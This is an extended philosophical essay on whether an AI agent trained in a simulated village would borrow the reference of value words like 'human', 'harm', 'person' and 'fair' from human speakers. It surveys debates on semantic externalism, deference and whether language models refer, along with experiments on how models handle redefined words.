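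This drawback is minor if the agent defers to outside speakers who use "friend" in the ordinary way, because its word then refers to friends whether it defers or not. Deference also gives some protection against a defective concept, such as an idea of pain formed by watching simulated people wince. Still, designers might reasonably prefer an agent that defers about "human" and relies on its own understanding of "friend".

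It isn't obvious that the agents could use "friend" without deferring to anyone. If deference is only a disposition to accept correction, as Thuns thinks, then most people probably defer about most words, including "friend". Chalmers has heard it suggested that every use of every word is deferential. He thinks the standard arguments don't come close to showing this, but for anyone who believes it, he suggests comparing whole communities instead of single speakers. "Friend" would then be neutral if any two communities that were internally alike had to mean the same thing by it, whatever their surroundings. On that version, an agent can mean friends by "friend" without ever leaving the village, but only if it belongs to a community that uses the word properly.

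### Are the villagers persons?

Since John Locke in the 17th century, many philosophers have used "person" for any being that can think, reason and be aware of itself over time, whatever its species. This is a mental concept, so it should carry over from the simulation to the real world, and an agent that had it would recognize the patients in the opening hospital example as persons. That example depended on the possibility that "person" is true only of things of the villagers' kind, which would be plausible if "person" meant "human".

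It might also be right to think that the villagers are persons. Chalmers argues in *Précis of Reality+* that simulated beings can in principle have full moral status, meaning that they can matter morally in roughly the way human beings do. He thinks this status requires consciousness but not emotion, so a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing, would lack it. If "person" means a being with this status, then whether the villagers are persons depends largely on whether they are conscious.

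If they are, the agent should care about them as well as the patients, and may have to weigh one group against the other. Suppose a storm cuts the power, and the hospital's generator can run either two ventilators or the computer that contains five thousand villagers. Pausing the village might do no harm if someone can restart it later. But if the villagers' memories would be lost, the choice is much harder. The designers may have hoped the agent would save the patients without hesitation, but an agent whose word "person" refers to everything it should might not, and we can't tell from a theory of reference whether that would be wrong.

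If the villagers aren't conscious, the agent never rescued anyone in its childhood. Learning this might be unpleasant, but it is much safer than concluding that there is nobody to harm in the hospital.

Deferring to human speakers wouldn't settle whether the villagers are persons. Most people have never had to decide whether a conscious piece of software is a person, and lawyers call companies persons. If the AI borrows the word "person" from such a community, there may be no fact about whether it applies to the villagers. It clearly applies to hospital patients, though, which may be enough for designers who worry mainly about the hospital. The third premise then holds in a weaker form, in which the community's word "person" refers to real people but may also refer to simulated people.

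### Virtual and genuine instances

The same problem arises for things and events. Chalmers, in *Le virtuel et le réel*, thinks that a virtual kitten isn't a kitten but a virtual library is a library. Grabarczyk (2024), in *What Is Real in Virtual Reality?*, warns against assuming that only physical things are genuine, since the money in a bank account is genuine but not physical in the ordinary sense. Being physical isn't enough to make something genuine either, as Monopoly money shows. Some cases fall in between, and people may have to negotiate whether, for example, a toy sword sharp enough to kill someone is a sword.

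Simulations are full of such cases because they copy some features of a thing and leave out others. *Virtual Reality*, by the game scholar Jesper Juul, distinguishes objects the program lets users operate, such as a light switch they can turn on, from objects they can only look at. A simulated village could treat injuries the same way. Its designers might program a burned villager to walk more slowly and work less, but show the family's grief only as a sad face on the screen. Much of what makes burns harmful would then be missing from the agent's examples of harm.

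Chalmers goes further and argues that virtual objects are real even when they aren't genuine. In *Reality+* (2022), he gives five criteria for calling something real: it exists, it has effects, it doesn't depend on anyone's mind, it is roughly as it seems, and it is a genuine instance of its kind. A virtual car in an ordinary headset meets the first four but isn't a genuine car.

Koch replies in *Chalmers on virtual reality* that people acting out *The Lord of the Rings* meet the same four criteria. The actors exist, affect each other, don't depend on anyone's mind and needn't fool anybody. Yet when a bystander says that Gandalf has saved Frodo's life, no one has really saved a life. Koch takes the bystander to mean that the actors are doing something that counts, in the story, as Gandalf saving Frodo. He thinks we should treat a virtual can of Coke the same way, as real computer code that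 counts as a Coke only in a fiction.

This seems right about a visitor who puts on a headset for an hour, but less clearly right about the agent. Koch grants, for the sake of argument, that things in a permanent simulation would be real and genuine for those who had always lived there, and the agent has always lived in the village. So when its teacher, speaking through an avatar, says the agent has saved the miller's life, the teacher may be describing a fiction while the agent takes the remark literally.

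Koch's analysis partly answers the worry that people who teach an agent inside a game use their words to refer to simulated things. The bystander's word "life" keeps its ordinary meaning, and so might a player's word "harm". But the bystander's audience knows that the actors are acting. A child who learned "save" and "life" only from actors in costume, without ever being told that it was a play, would probably not learn what we mean by those words.

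Koch makes an exception for conversation. When two people meet as avatars in a virtual café, the waiter and the coffee are fictional, but the people really meet and talk. They can therefore make real promises, insult each other and give or refuse consent. An outside speaker can teach the agent the words "promise", "insult" and "consent" with genuine examples. Words like "burn" and "starve" have no genuine examples in the village unless its inhabitants can suffer.

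### Does "fair" depend on local causes?

Moral words are the hardest to sort. In the early 20th century, the British philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness can't be any natural property, such as being pleasant, because one can always sensibly ask whether something with that property is good. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* explains that the Cornell realists replied using ideas from Kripke and Putnam. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and it was. Similarly, goodness might turn out to be a natural property even though the definition of "good" doesn't mention it.

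Boyd, one of this group, holds that moral statements are true or false largely independently of our opinions, and that words like "good", "fair" and "just" usually correspond to real properties. On his theory, roughly, a word refers to a property if causal processes tend to make what people say with the word more nearly true of that property over time. These processes include recognizing instances of the property, passing on true beliefs and deferring to experts. Boyd thinks "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support each other, such as friendship and cooperation.

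If this is correct, the third premise is true of moral words. But an agent's moral words could instead refer to something else in the village. Suppose the designers made the villagers' welfare depend almost entirely on how much grain they own. The villagers call things "good" when they increase the harvest, and they keep correcting their misjudgments through experience. On a theory like Boyd's, the agent's word "good" might refer to whatever increases the harvest, so the agent would need to defer to outside speakers about "good" as much as about "human".

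In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth against this kind of theory. Muñoz gives a short version in *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, in which pleasure regulates our use of "good" and beauty regulates its use on a twin planet. One of us says that only pleasure is good, and a twin denies it. On the causal theory, their words refer to different properties, so they are talking past each other, as Oscar and his twin would be if they argued about whether water is H2O. But it seems obvious that the two speakers disagree about what is good.

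The village version gives the same impression. Suppose the agent learned "fair" in a simulated village where people always divided things equally, and now says it is fair to give every patient the same share of a scarce drug. A nurse says the sickest patients should get more. Hardly anyone would conclude that the agent must be talking about some property of simulated villages, so that both could be right.

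*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends Boyd's theory by pointing to its epistemic condition on reference. For "good" to refer to a property, the property must prompt people to say "good", and what they say must also tend to become true of it. So the thought experiment can't establish that two communities refer to different things just by stipulating that different things prompt their words. By the same reasoning, if the agent and the nurse would both improve their views about fairness by considering the same arguments, they might already be referring to the same property.

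Janice Dowell instead argues that our intuition that the twin's word means the same as ours is poor evidence. English speakers have some authority about what English words mean because they are competent in English, but nobody is a competent speaker of Twin English. This is a good point about an invented planet, but whether it applies to an agent in a hospital again depends on which community the agent belongs to. If the agent has joined ours, its "fair" is our word, but if it hasn't, our strong impression that it disagrees with the nurse is weak evidence that the two mean the same thing by "fair".

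If Horgan and Timmons are right, deference can't work for "fair" as it does for "elm". Perhaps people are talking about the same thing when they use a word to decide what to do and to justify themselves to each other, whatever prompts them to use it. The agent could then refer to fairness by learning this practice from other speakers and taking part in it, without relying on them to pick out a particular property. Or perhaps moral words express attitudes and don't refer to properties at all, which is closer to what Horgan and Timmons came to believe. In that case the third premise is false of "fair", and the agent can't acquire a referent for the word by deferring to other speakers, because their word has none.

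### Whom should the agent ask?

*Good on Twin Earth* also contrasts moral words with words like "water", but it holds that moral words still refer. We defer to scientists about the true nature of water, but we don't think we should defer to them about the true nature of rightness or justice. We change our minds about justice because our moral theory has changed, and scientific findings matter only if that theory makes them relevant. The paper suggests that our moral beliefs are regulated by a kind of thing that matters morally, which needn't matter to science.

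An agent that looks for experts on "fair", as it would for "human", may not find any. Moral philosophers know more than most people about theories of fairness, but they disagree about which theory is correct, and few people would accept an allocation of kidneys just because a philosopher had approved it. Cappelen and Deutsch's example of tallness shows that people can discuss a subject without experts, but mistakes about who is tall are less likely to cause serious harm than mistakes about what is fair. The best authority on whether "pain" applies to a patient is usually the patient.

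Communities also disagree, and the agent may belong to more than one. Some Jehovah's Witnesses would rather die than accept a blood transfusion. A surgeon may think a transfusion would save such a patient from harm, while the patient thinks the transfusion would itself be a terrible harm. If they mean the same thing by "harm", the agent can mean it too, though it still has to decide who is right, or whether the patient's refusal settles the matter anyway. If they mean different things, the agent's word might refer to what one of them means, or partially refer to both, as "mass" did. Counting how many people side with the surgeon wouldn't show which possibility is true.

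Following a value word back to its source may not avoid the problem. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes a theory that extends Kripke's chains of speakers to moral words such as "right", so that everyone on the chain means the same thing, however much they disagree. But the paper reports that defenders of such theories have struggled to explain real moral disagreement and the purpose of moral inquiry. The purpose is a problem because, if we learned that the people who coined "right" had used it for obedience to their chief, we wouldn't conclude that we should have been looking for that.

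### When the whole community is wrong

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in his *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature and that slavery is just for them. Most free Greeks seem to have accepted slavery, although Aristotle mentions critics who considered it unjust. Enslaved people left hardly any record of what they thought, so the surviving uses of "just" come mostly from people who could own them.

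A village library of ancient books might well include Aristotle's. Suppose an agent there learns its moral words from Aristotle and his contemporaries, in translation, and defers to them. What does the agent mean when it later says that slavery is just?

It is hard to believe that "just" refers to whatever the community agrees to call just. If it did, the agent's statement would be true in its own sense of the word, and the agent could never discover that the Greeks were wrong. We translate Aristotle's word as "just" and say that he was mistaken about slavery, which would make no sense if his word had merely referred to what his neighbors approved of. Similarly, we say that people who called whales fish were wrong about whales, not that "fish" used to refer to whales as well. On Boyd's theory, and on most theories that make moral truth independent of opinion, the Greeks could have been referring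 to justice even though nearly all of them misjudged a central case.

An agent that deferred only semantically to speakers in a slaveholding society would mean what they meant by "just", but it could still work out that slavery is unjust and disagree with them about justice. An agent that also deferred to them epistemically would have accepted their badly mistaken beliefs about who may own whom. Designers today can't rule out that we are making a comparable mistake, perhaps about animals or simulated minds, so they might want an agent that means what we mean by "just" but can reject what nearly all of us believe about justice. If such an agent told a hospital that its rules on consent were unjust, it would be talking about justice whether it had noticed something we had missed or was mistaken.

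## Whether an AI can intend to use words as humans do

An agent that calls a hospital's rules unjust is talking about justice only if it means by "unjust" what other speakers mean. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a word must intend to use it the same way as the people they heard it from. If he was right, an AI that can't form this intention can't borrow reference from anyone, even if it talks to excellent human teachers for years.

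Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for language models, since no agent like the one in the village exists yet. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds five positions in the dispute:

- models have only syntax, meaning patterns in which words follow which;
- they also grasp how words relate to other words, but they don't refer to anything;
- they refer because their internal map of the world resembles the world;
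- they refer because they belong to the right chains of communication;
- only chatbots refer, because people gave them feedback during training.

Søgaard thinks that internal maps and chains both matter, but that color words depend more on the map, while names depend more on the chains. The deference argument relies on the chains, as do Mandelkern and Linzen.

### Luke and the ants

Suppose that at a picnic you notice ants crawling through the sand in a pattern that looks just like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends you that sentence as a text message. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the ants haven't said anything, whereas Luke has said something false about Peano. (It was Gödel who proved incompleteness.)

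Luke knows of Peano only from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. He might guess that people in Peano's day called him "Peano", but even this could be wrong if everyone called both men "Georg Kreisel" during their lifetimes and they got their present names later. Like Izzy, who made the same mistake, Luke would still be talking about Peano, because the article made him part of the community that uses the name.

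Suppose that a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. The model knows nothing useful about Peano, but neither does Luke, so if Luke can still refer to Peano, the model's ignorance wouldn't prevent it from doing so. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that we should ask whether the model belongs to the community. One might require members to draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Models should be able to do this, since they specialize in connections between words. If members must have certain intentions, it is harder to say whether models qualify.

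### How much does a speaker have to intend?

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish thick intentions from thin ones. A speaker with a *thick* intention means to refer to whoever or whatever fits her main beliefs. Luke has one because he wants to speak truly and so means to talk about whoever proved incompleteness. If thick intentions determined reference, he would be referring to Gödel, but he isn't.

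A speaker with a *thin* intention means her word to refer to whatever its history in her community makes it refer to. She might have it explicitly, by thinking something like "I'm using this name for whoever my community uses it for". Hardly anyone thinks this when they talk, so reference can't require it. She might also have it implicitly. A small child who says that Grandma lives in Leeds couldn't explain what a speech community is, but she seems in some sense to treat herself as one speaker among others and to use "Leeds" as they do.

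Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have an implicit thin intention. Someone could argue that models lack something intending requires, whether that is consciousness, an understanding of other minds, a representation of oneself or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen reply only that we shouldn't hold models to a standard that children would fail. They also observe that people readily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, but this is weak evidence of intention, since people also say that a car doesn't want to start.

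### The case that models intend nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack even the implicit intention and that their words therefore mean nothing. In one of their examples, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to be talking about a baseball bat. But what she said still seems false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant.

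They use the term *weak deference* for the view that a speaker's word has its usual meaning if she acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it with that meaning. They attribute this view to Mandelkern and Linzen and think it leaves out the intention to defer. They cite Kripke's example of a man who calls his aardvark "Napoleon" even though he got the name from people who were talking about the emperor.

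Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Sita intends to talk about the animal because a thought containing her concept of that animal causes her to speak. The intention they require doesn't involve silently resolving to follow the rules of English. Similarly, a student who reads about Peano on an unreliable website gets a new concept of Peano. She can combine it with her other concepts, perhaps to wonder whether Peano was Italian, and she expresses it by using his name. If she later names an aardvark "Peano", she needs another concept for the aardvark, and which Peano she means depends on which concept she is expressing.

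They give several reasons for thinking that nothing in a language model works like this:

- The model receives text in fragments called tokens, which often don't match words or other meaningful units.
- It represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or baseball.
- The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers indicates that they stand for language.
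- Its training teaches it to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one.

The argument from "bat" is probably the weakest. A model starts with the same numbers for both kinds of bat, but it then adjusts them to fit the surrounding words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) emphasizes this dependence on context, which is how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Sita also hears the same sound for both kinds of bat, and her brain cells aren't labeled as dealing with language.

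The argument from prediction works only if we can infer what happens inside a system from what it learned to do. But Søgaard points out that most models are far too small to memorize their training text, so they must predict it some other way. One good way to predict what people will write about the subway is to represent the subway. It is therefore partly an empirical question whether a model has something that works like Sita's concept, and whether that causes the model's words. Rhee cites evidence that models contain stable internal features for particular things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but thinks it shows at most a derivative kind of reference.

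### Is a word's history enough?

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, makes a different objection to Mandelkern and Linzen. He argues against what he calls *naive externalism*, the view that a word's history is enough to make it refer, without anyone's intentions.

To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to point to a difference between them. A naive externalist can explain why our word "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because XYZ has no part in the word's history. But that history doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water that anyone has pointed to also contained oxygen.

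One might reply that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure H2O but not to pure oxygen. Ostertag answers that chemists also ask for a glass of water when they want something from the tap, so speakers must defer only to what chemists say when doing science. Even in the lab, a chemist who wants a warm water bath is less particular than one whose experiment depends on which isotopes the water contains. A naive externalist has to explain how speakers defer to exactly the right uses without mentioning what those speakers believe, intend or can distinguish.

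Past uses of the words an agent needs involve just as many overlapping features. Nearly everything people have called "harm" involved a living body, and much of it also involved pain and somebody to blame. If past use alone determined what a word referred to, it would be hard to explain why the agent's word "harm" referred to harm rather than pain.

But this difficulty seems to concern how the community's word got its reference, not how anyone borrows it. If "water" already refers to H2O and not to oxygen, Luke can learn the word without knowing why it does. He still has to borrow the word, rather than merely repeat a sound that other people caused him to make. Kripke's intention distinguishes borrowing from mere repetition, and Ostertag regards it as essential to his account. He accepts that models' words could in principle refer if the models had such intentions, or if reference didn't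 require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Do words refer at all?

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy think the debate starts from a mistaken idea of reference. They are *semantic internalists*, who explain meaning by what goes on in people's minds, and they hold that people, not words, refer to things. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give the reader's mind the same data, and affect us differently only because we suspect that somebody meant something by the message.

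They ask whether a model would matter philosophically if it had learned only from photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences. They think it obviously wouldn't, even if it wrote as well as a model trained on Wikipedia. Mandelkern and Linzen should agree, because nobody ever used those trails to refer to anything. The example suggests that the history of the training text matters after all.

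Baggio and Murphy make a better point about the range of examples. They allow that externalism has some success with names and words for natural kinds, but they point out that we can't trace "democracy" or "love" back to a sample, and that it is hard to say who "us" refers to, or where "here" is, when a language model uses these words. This could be a problem for the deference argument, since "consent" is more like "democracy" than like "Peano". It may matter less than it seems, however, because "consent" probably carries over from the village without deference, while "human", which needs deference most, is a word for a natural kind.

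They propose *aboutness* as an alternative to reference. A model's summary of physics papers can be about electrons, and true or false of them, even if neither the model nor its words refer to electrons. This would be enough for someone who wants to check the summary. Designers who want an agent to care about patients need more, because the agent's report can be about patients even if nothing inside the agent is about them.

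### Ways to refer without intending to

Several philosophers think a model's words could refer even if the model intends nothing. Some follow Cappelen and Deutsch in denying that reference requires deference. If the right causal connections are enough for reference, a model's lack of intentions wouldn't prevent its words from referring. Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that an AI system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training, which is Evans's theory of names without the beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this theory can pick out the wrong person when many people share a name. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a bank's chatbot learned about "Muhammad", then on this theory the chatbot would be talking about the boxer when it told another Muhammad his credit score. They also object that most effects don't represent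 their causes. The credit score example is convincing only if the chatbot doesn't distinguish between people called Muhammad, and a good chatbot may distinguish between them much as people do.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a page of a biography that comes loose and flies into a malfunctioning photocopier. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though nobody intended to make a copy. Language models usually write new sentences, so copying alone doesn't explain what they produce. A program that picked words at random from a library might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by accident, but Lederman and Mahowald think the string as a whole would mean nothing. A language model is different because it turns text that makes sense into more text that makes sense, and it would have produced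 gibberish if it had learned from gibberish. Their account depends on this sensitivity to the training text being enough to pass meaning on from the human text to the new sentences.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns. If everyone had spoken a language with the same sentences as English but completely different meanings, the model would have learned the same parameters and written the same things. This is true, but speakers of that language would have understood both those sentences and the model's. The example changes what the text means but not whether it is intelligible, so an externalist would treat it as another Twin Earth case.

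A more serious limitation for the village is that Lederman and Mahowald explain how written words refer, not how the thing that produced them does. The photocopied page refers to Shakespeare even though the photocopier has no concept of him. Designers therefore can't use this account to determine whether an agent has the right thing in mind.

In the second half of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models may have intentions after all. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, and the model presumably didn't copy this use from anyone. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre.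 According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and intentions if assuming it has them explains its behavior well. Interpretationists should therefore count this example as evidence of an intention, but someone who thinks intentions require consciousness doesn't have to.

The philosopher Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that names in their text refer anyway. On his account, when speakers learn a name, something has to ensure that they will go on using it as others have. An intention does this in people, and the design does it in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as its training text does. After that, he thinks, the name keeps its reference as long as speakers don't decide to use it differently, since people use names fairly automatically and don't renew their intentions each time.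 Kripke wanted to exclude the man who hears a name and gives it to his aardvark, and a system that can't rename things at will can't do that.

This argument depends on the claim that the model's design keeps its use of names in line with ours. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a 2026 essay in the online journal nonsite.org, denies this. It compares a model's training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, from which we could learn nothing about what Kant meant. The essay supports this partly by quoting ChatGPT's description of how it works, but ChatGPT also says there that it is repeating public documents and not examining itself. Even a method that uses only word sequences could keep a name's use steady, which is all Koch needs.

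*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that a model's words get their reference from its designers' intentions. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" is displaying a truth, though it intends nothing, because somebody designed it to report the temperature. Similarly, if a father and son who are both called Samuel share an email account, each automatic message from their bank is about one Samuel or the other, even if nobody at the bank has ever thought of either. On this view, a model's sentences can be true or false because its designers set out to build something that gives true and relevant answers, and succeeded.

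Against such views, Lederman and Mahowald imagine two teams that build the same language model, one to calculate how probable sentences are and the other to chat with people. It would be odd if only the chatbot's sentences meant anything. The same goes for agents. If a games company and a hospital raised identical agents in identical villages, their designers' intentions might give the word "person" different references, but the agents would act the same way when they met patients. Similarly, a thermostat whose sensor is in the wrong room may still count as misrepresenting the temperature of the room it heats, but it will heat that room according to the temperature where the sensor is.

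Training on human feedback is another possible source of reference. Rhee describes a theory by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière on which a model's internal states refer if they carry information about the world and training selected them for doing so. On Lederman and Mahowald's reading of an earlier version, this selection comes mainly from human feedback in current models, because the people giving it hold the model to a standard of truth. Søgaard objects that feedback might leave a model unchanged because it was already as good as it could be. Two models could then be identical, yet only the one that had received feedback would refer to anything. This objection won't persuade a committed externalist, who already thinks that identical speakers can differ in what they refer to. But it shows that designers couldn't tell from the finished network whether its words refer.

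### What experiments have measured

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test directly whether language models use words deferentially. The closest experiments test what models do when someone gives a familiar word a new meaning. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026), nine models translated Mandarin sentences into English. Each prompt redefined a familiar word, for example by saying that the Mandarin word for "programmer" means "apple". The models used the new meaning in about 75% of their translations.

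The rate depended on how the prompt introduced the new meaning:

| How the prompt introduced the new meaning | Translations that used it |
|---|---|
| Follow this even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84% |
| A bare dictionary entry | 82% |
| The word's meaning in a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 78% |
| A rule in a language game | 72% |
| Use what you know of Mandarin and ignore new rules | 60% |

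In a separate test, saying that the word "may mean" the new thing lowered the overall rate from 75% to 57%. A speaker who defers should care who uses a word in the new way, but these models were slightly less likely to adopt the new meaning when the prompt mentioned a variety of the language than when it gave only a dictionary entry. They also often used the new meaning when told to ignore it. That might mean that a definition in the prompt influences a model whether or not anyone with authority endorses it. The instruction may also have confused the models, since it told them to ignore new rules and then stated one.

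It is hard to draw conclusions about the strongest current models from these results. Eight of the nine models were open models from 2024 and 2025, some with only a few billion parameters. Within each family, the larger model adopted the new meaning more often. When Wu and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got better at obeying the instruction to ignore the new meaning, while two Qwen models adopted it almost every time.

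*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that one later sentence could preserve, weaken or reverse the effect of a redefinition, so the model didn't treat the new meaning as a fixed rule. This is a little like accepting correction, but deference also involves reassessing what one has already said. When the linguist corrected Alf about synecdoches, Alf concluded that what he had said about Cicero was false.

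To test for this, one speaker could teach a model an unfamiliar word wrongly and have it make some claims with the word. Other speakers would then explain how everyone else uses the word. If the model said that its earlier claims had been false, it would be treating the word as having had the community's meaning all along. If it said that they had been true in the first speaker's sense, it would be treating the word as having had that speaker's meaning when it made them.

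### An agent that wants things

Most of the reasons for denying that language models have intentions don't apply to the agent in the village. On Cannell's plan, it has drives, gets on with others by learning to predict what they want, and learns from what happens when it speaks.

| Objection to language models | Does it apply to a brain-like agent? |
|---|---|
| They have no goals of their own | No, it acts and speaks to get what it wants |
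| They don't understand other minds | Probably not, since it must predict its neighbors |
| They receive fragments of text instead of words | No, if it learns words by hearing people use them |
| Nothing tells them that their data is language | No, it finds that neighbors answer when it speaks |
| They aren't anywhere, so "here" refers to nothing | Partly, since it has a place, but only in the village |
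| Intending requires consciousness | Unclear |
| A word's history leads back to too many things | Yes, if history is all that makes its words refer |
| They learned from many communities at once, so their reference may be indeterminate | Yes, if it learns from both villagers and outside speakers |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have trouble denying that such an agent intends to communicate. When it sees smoke over the miller's barn and shouts "fire", a thought about fire causes the shout, just as a thought about an animal caused Sita to say "bat". The agent may be unable to describe its intention, but three-year-olds also intend to communicate without being able to describe their intentions.

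An agent that has intentions may still not mean what its human teachers mean. Sita's word meant what her own concept was about, even though everyone around her understood it differently. When the agent says in the hospital that it will protect every person, the nurses think it means the patients. But if it is expressing a concept it formed by watching villagers, then by the same reasoning it may be talking about villagers. A model that has learned only from text is less likely to have this problem, since it got nearly all its concepts from what people wrote. Making an AI more like a brain makes it better able to borrow a word's reference, but also gives it more concepts of its own that the word could express instead.

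The result may depend on whether the word or the concept came first. The student who read about Peano had no concept of him until she saw his name, so her concept is about the person the name refers to. An agent might likewise first hear of consent from an outside speaker and build its concept around her word. But it will probably have learned to tell villagers from trees and sheep long before anyone says "person" to it. It would then attach the word to a concept it already had, as the man with the aardvark attached "Napoleon" to an animal he already owned. Designers might reduce this risk by having outside speakers introduce value words very early, though the speakers could hardly do this before the agent has noticed its neighbors.

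Some ways of avoiding the intention requirement also work less well for the agent. Koch can rely on the design of language models because developers build them to use words as people do. He notes that this isn't true of every possible AI, since someone could train one to depart from human usage. A brain-like agent learns words because they are useful to it, and it can give an old word a new use whenever that suits its purposes. Nothing in its design ensures that it uses words as people do, so it needs the intention that Kripke required of speakers.

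The AI also needs to intend to use words as the right people do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that "boot" can mean the storage space of a car in British English but not in Canadian English. If Sita says in Toronto that there is something in the boot, she can't reasonably intend to refer to part of a car, because she has no reason to think anyone will understand her that way. For the same reason, an agent that spends its days among villagers will normally intend to use "harm" as they do. It might use the word differently when it writes to an outside speaker, as bilingual people switch languages depending on whom they're talking to. In the hospital, where everyone it talks to is human, it would have good reason to adopt the human use.

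Correcting an agent may not reveal whose use of a word it follows, because agents can accept corrections for various reasons. If the agent says that a frightened patient has come to no harm and a nurse tells it that fear can be a harm, it may well start to say so too. But it might do this only because it gets rewards for using "harm" as its trainers like. Similarly, a new hotel employee who learns to call customers "guests" hasn't changed his mind about what a guest is, and he goes back to his old use when his shift ends. It would be better evidence of deference if the agent reviewed its past without prompting and concluded that it had been wrong to think the miller's frightened children were unharmed. Even that would be weak evidence if its trainers had ever rewarded it for saying such things.

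## Whether the agent knows enough to defer

An agent might sincerely intend to use "harm" as human speakers do but know too little to do so. Its idea of harm could be so far off that nobody could discuss harm sensibly with it. It could also be wrong about who the human speakers are, since it learned the word "human" in the village too. So even if an AI can have the intention that Kripke required, this one may lack the competence that deference presupposes.

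### Tigers and snowballs

People who rely on experts still have to know something themselves. Putnam says that a speaker needs some particular ideas and skills connected with a word to play his part in the division of linguistic labor. He imagines someone who knows only that tigers are physical objects. This person can truly say "tigers have mass" and can ask for a tiger. But if he points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, there isn't much point in discussing tigers with him.

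He lacks a *stereotype*, Putnam's term for the conventional idea of a kind of thing that a community expects anyone who uses the word to have. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes. It needn't be true of every tiger, since an albino tiger is still a tiger, and a stereotype can even be badly wrong. Putnam's example is gold, which people think of as yellow although, he says, it is nearly white when pure. Pure gold is in fact yellow, but Putnam's mistake supports his view, since he was still talking about gold when he made it.

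How much a speaker must know depends on the word and the community. A speaker needs to know almost nothing to use a proper name. To count as knowing the words, English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards, but they don't have to be able to tell elms from beeches. Putnam imagines a tribe in which someone who can't tell elms from beeches doesn't count as knowing those words.

Knowing enough to pass muster with other speakers is a condition on acquiring a word, not on referring with it. Putnam says that a speaker has *acquired* a word if his use of it passes muster and his place in the world and in his community gives the word its standard extension. The man with the snowball doesn't pass muster, but his word "tiger" is still true of tigers, which is why his question has a correct answer. So an agent with a poor idea of harm could still refer to harm, provided it stood in the right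 relation to the community. There must be some limit, because Putnam also says that some ways of using a word would keep us from giving it its standard extension, but he doesn't say where the limit is.

The agent probably learns enough in the village to defer to human speakers about "dog". If the designers did a decent job, it knows that dogs have four legs, bark and like scraps, and it could talk easily with any dog owner. But the experience that gives it this good stereotype also gives it thousands of samples that are simulated dogs rather than real ones, and these compete to be what its word refers to. An agent that knew dogs only from its teachers' letters would have a thinner stereotype, but there would be less competition from simulated dogs.

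"Harm" is harder because harm doesn't look like anything in particular. Fires and thefts might teach the agent that harm leaves somebody worse off. But suppose the designers borrowed a convention from video games and put a green bar over each villager's head that shrinks whenever the villager gets hurt. The agent may come to think of harm as whatever makes the bar shrink. If it then watched a surgeon in the hospital, where nobody has a bar, operate on the wrong knee and asked whether this could really be harm, it would be like the man with the snowball. Its question might still be about harm, and the answer would be yes.

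The designers would notice this mistake quickly. They might take much longer to notice that the agent recognizes burns and hunger but not humiliation or a missed diagnosis whose effects appear a year later. An idea of harm can work well in the village and badly everywhere else. Putnam makes a similar point about witches in 17th-century New England. The belief that witches made pacts with Satan helped people communicate, but only with others who accepted it.

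Outside speakers can improve the agent's poor stereotype of harm by telling it more about harm, as long as it believes them. Its lack of minimum competence is therefore a fairly modest obstacle, but the fact that it doesn't know who its teachers are looks more serious.

### Which humans?

Suppose the designers tell the agent to use "harm" to mean whatever humans mean by it. This instruction helps only if the agent's word "human" already refers to real humans. But "human" is the value word whose reference depends most clearly on where the agent learned it. If it refers to the villagers in the simulation, an obedient agent will use "harm" to mean whatever those villagers mean by it.

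The designers could try to correct "human" first, by telling the agent to use it as humans do, but this has the same defect. They could say "real humans", but the agent learned "real" in the village as well, where real bread was what the baker sold and the other kind was painted on his sign. The instruction seems to lead to a regress:

1. To refer to real harm, the agent must defer to real humans.
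2. To defer to real humans, it must distinguish them from villagers.
3. It distinguishes them with the word "human", whose reference it acquired in the village.
4. So it must first defer to real humans about the word "human", which requires it to distinguish them from villagers.

A person who defers to botanists about elms doesn't have this problem, because her words for people already refer to people.

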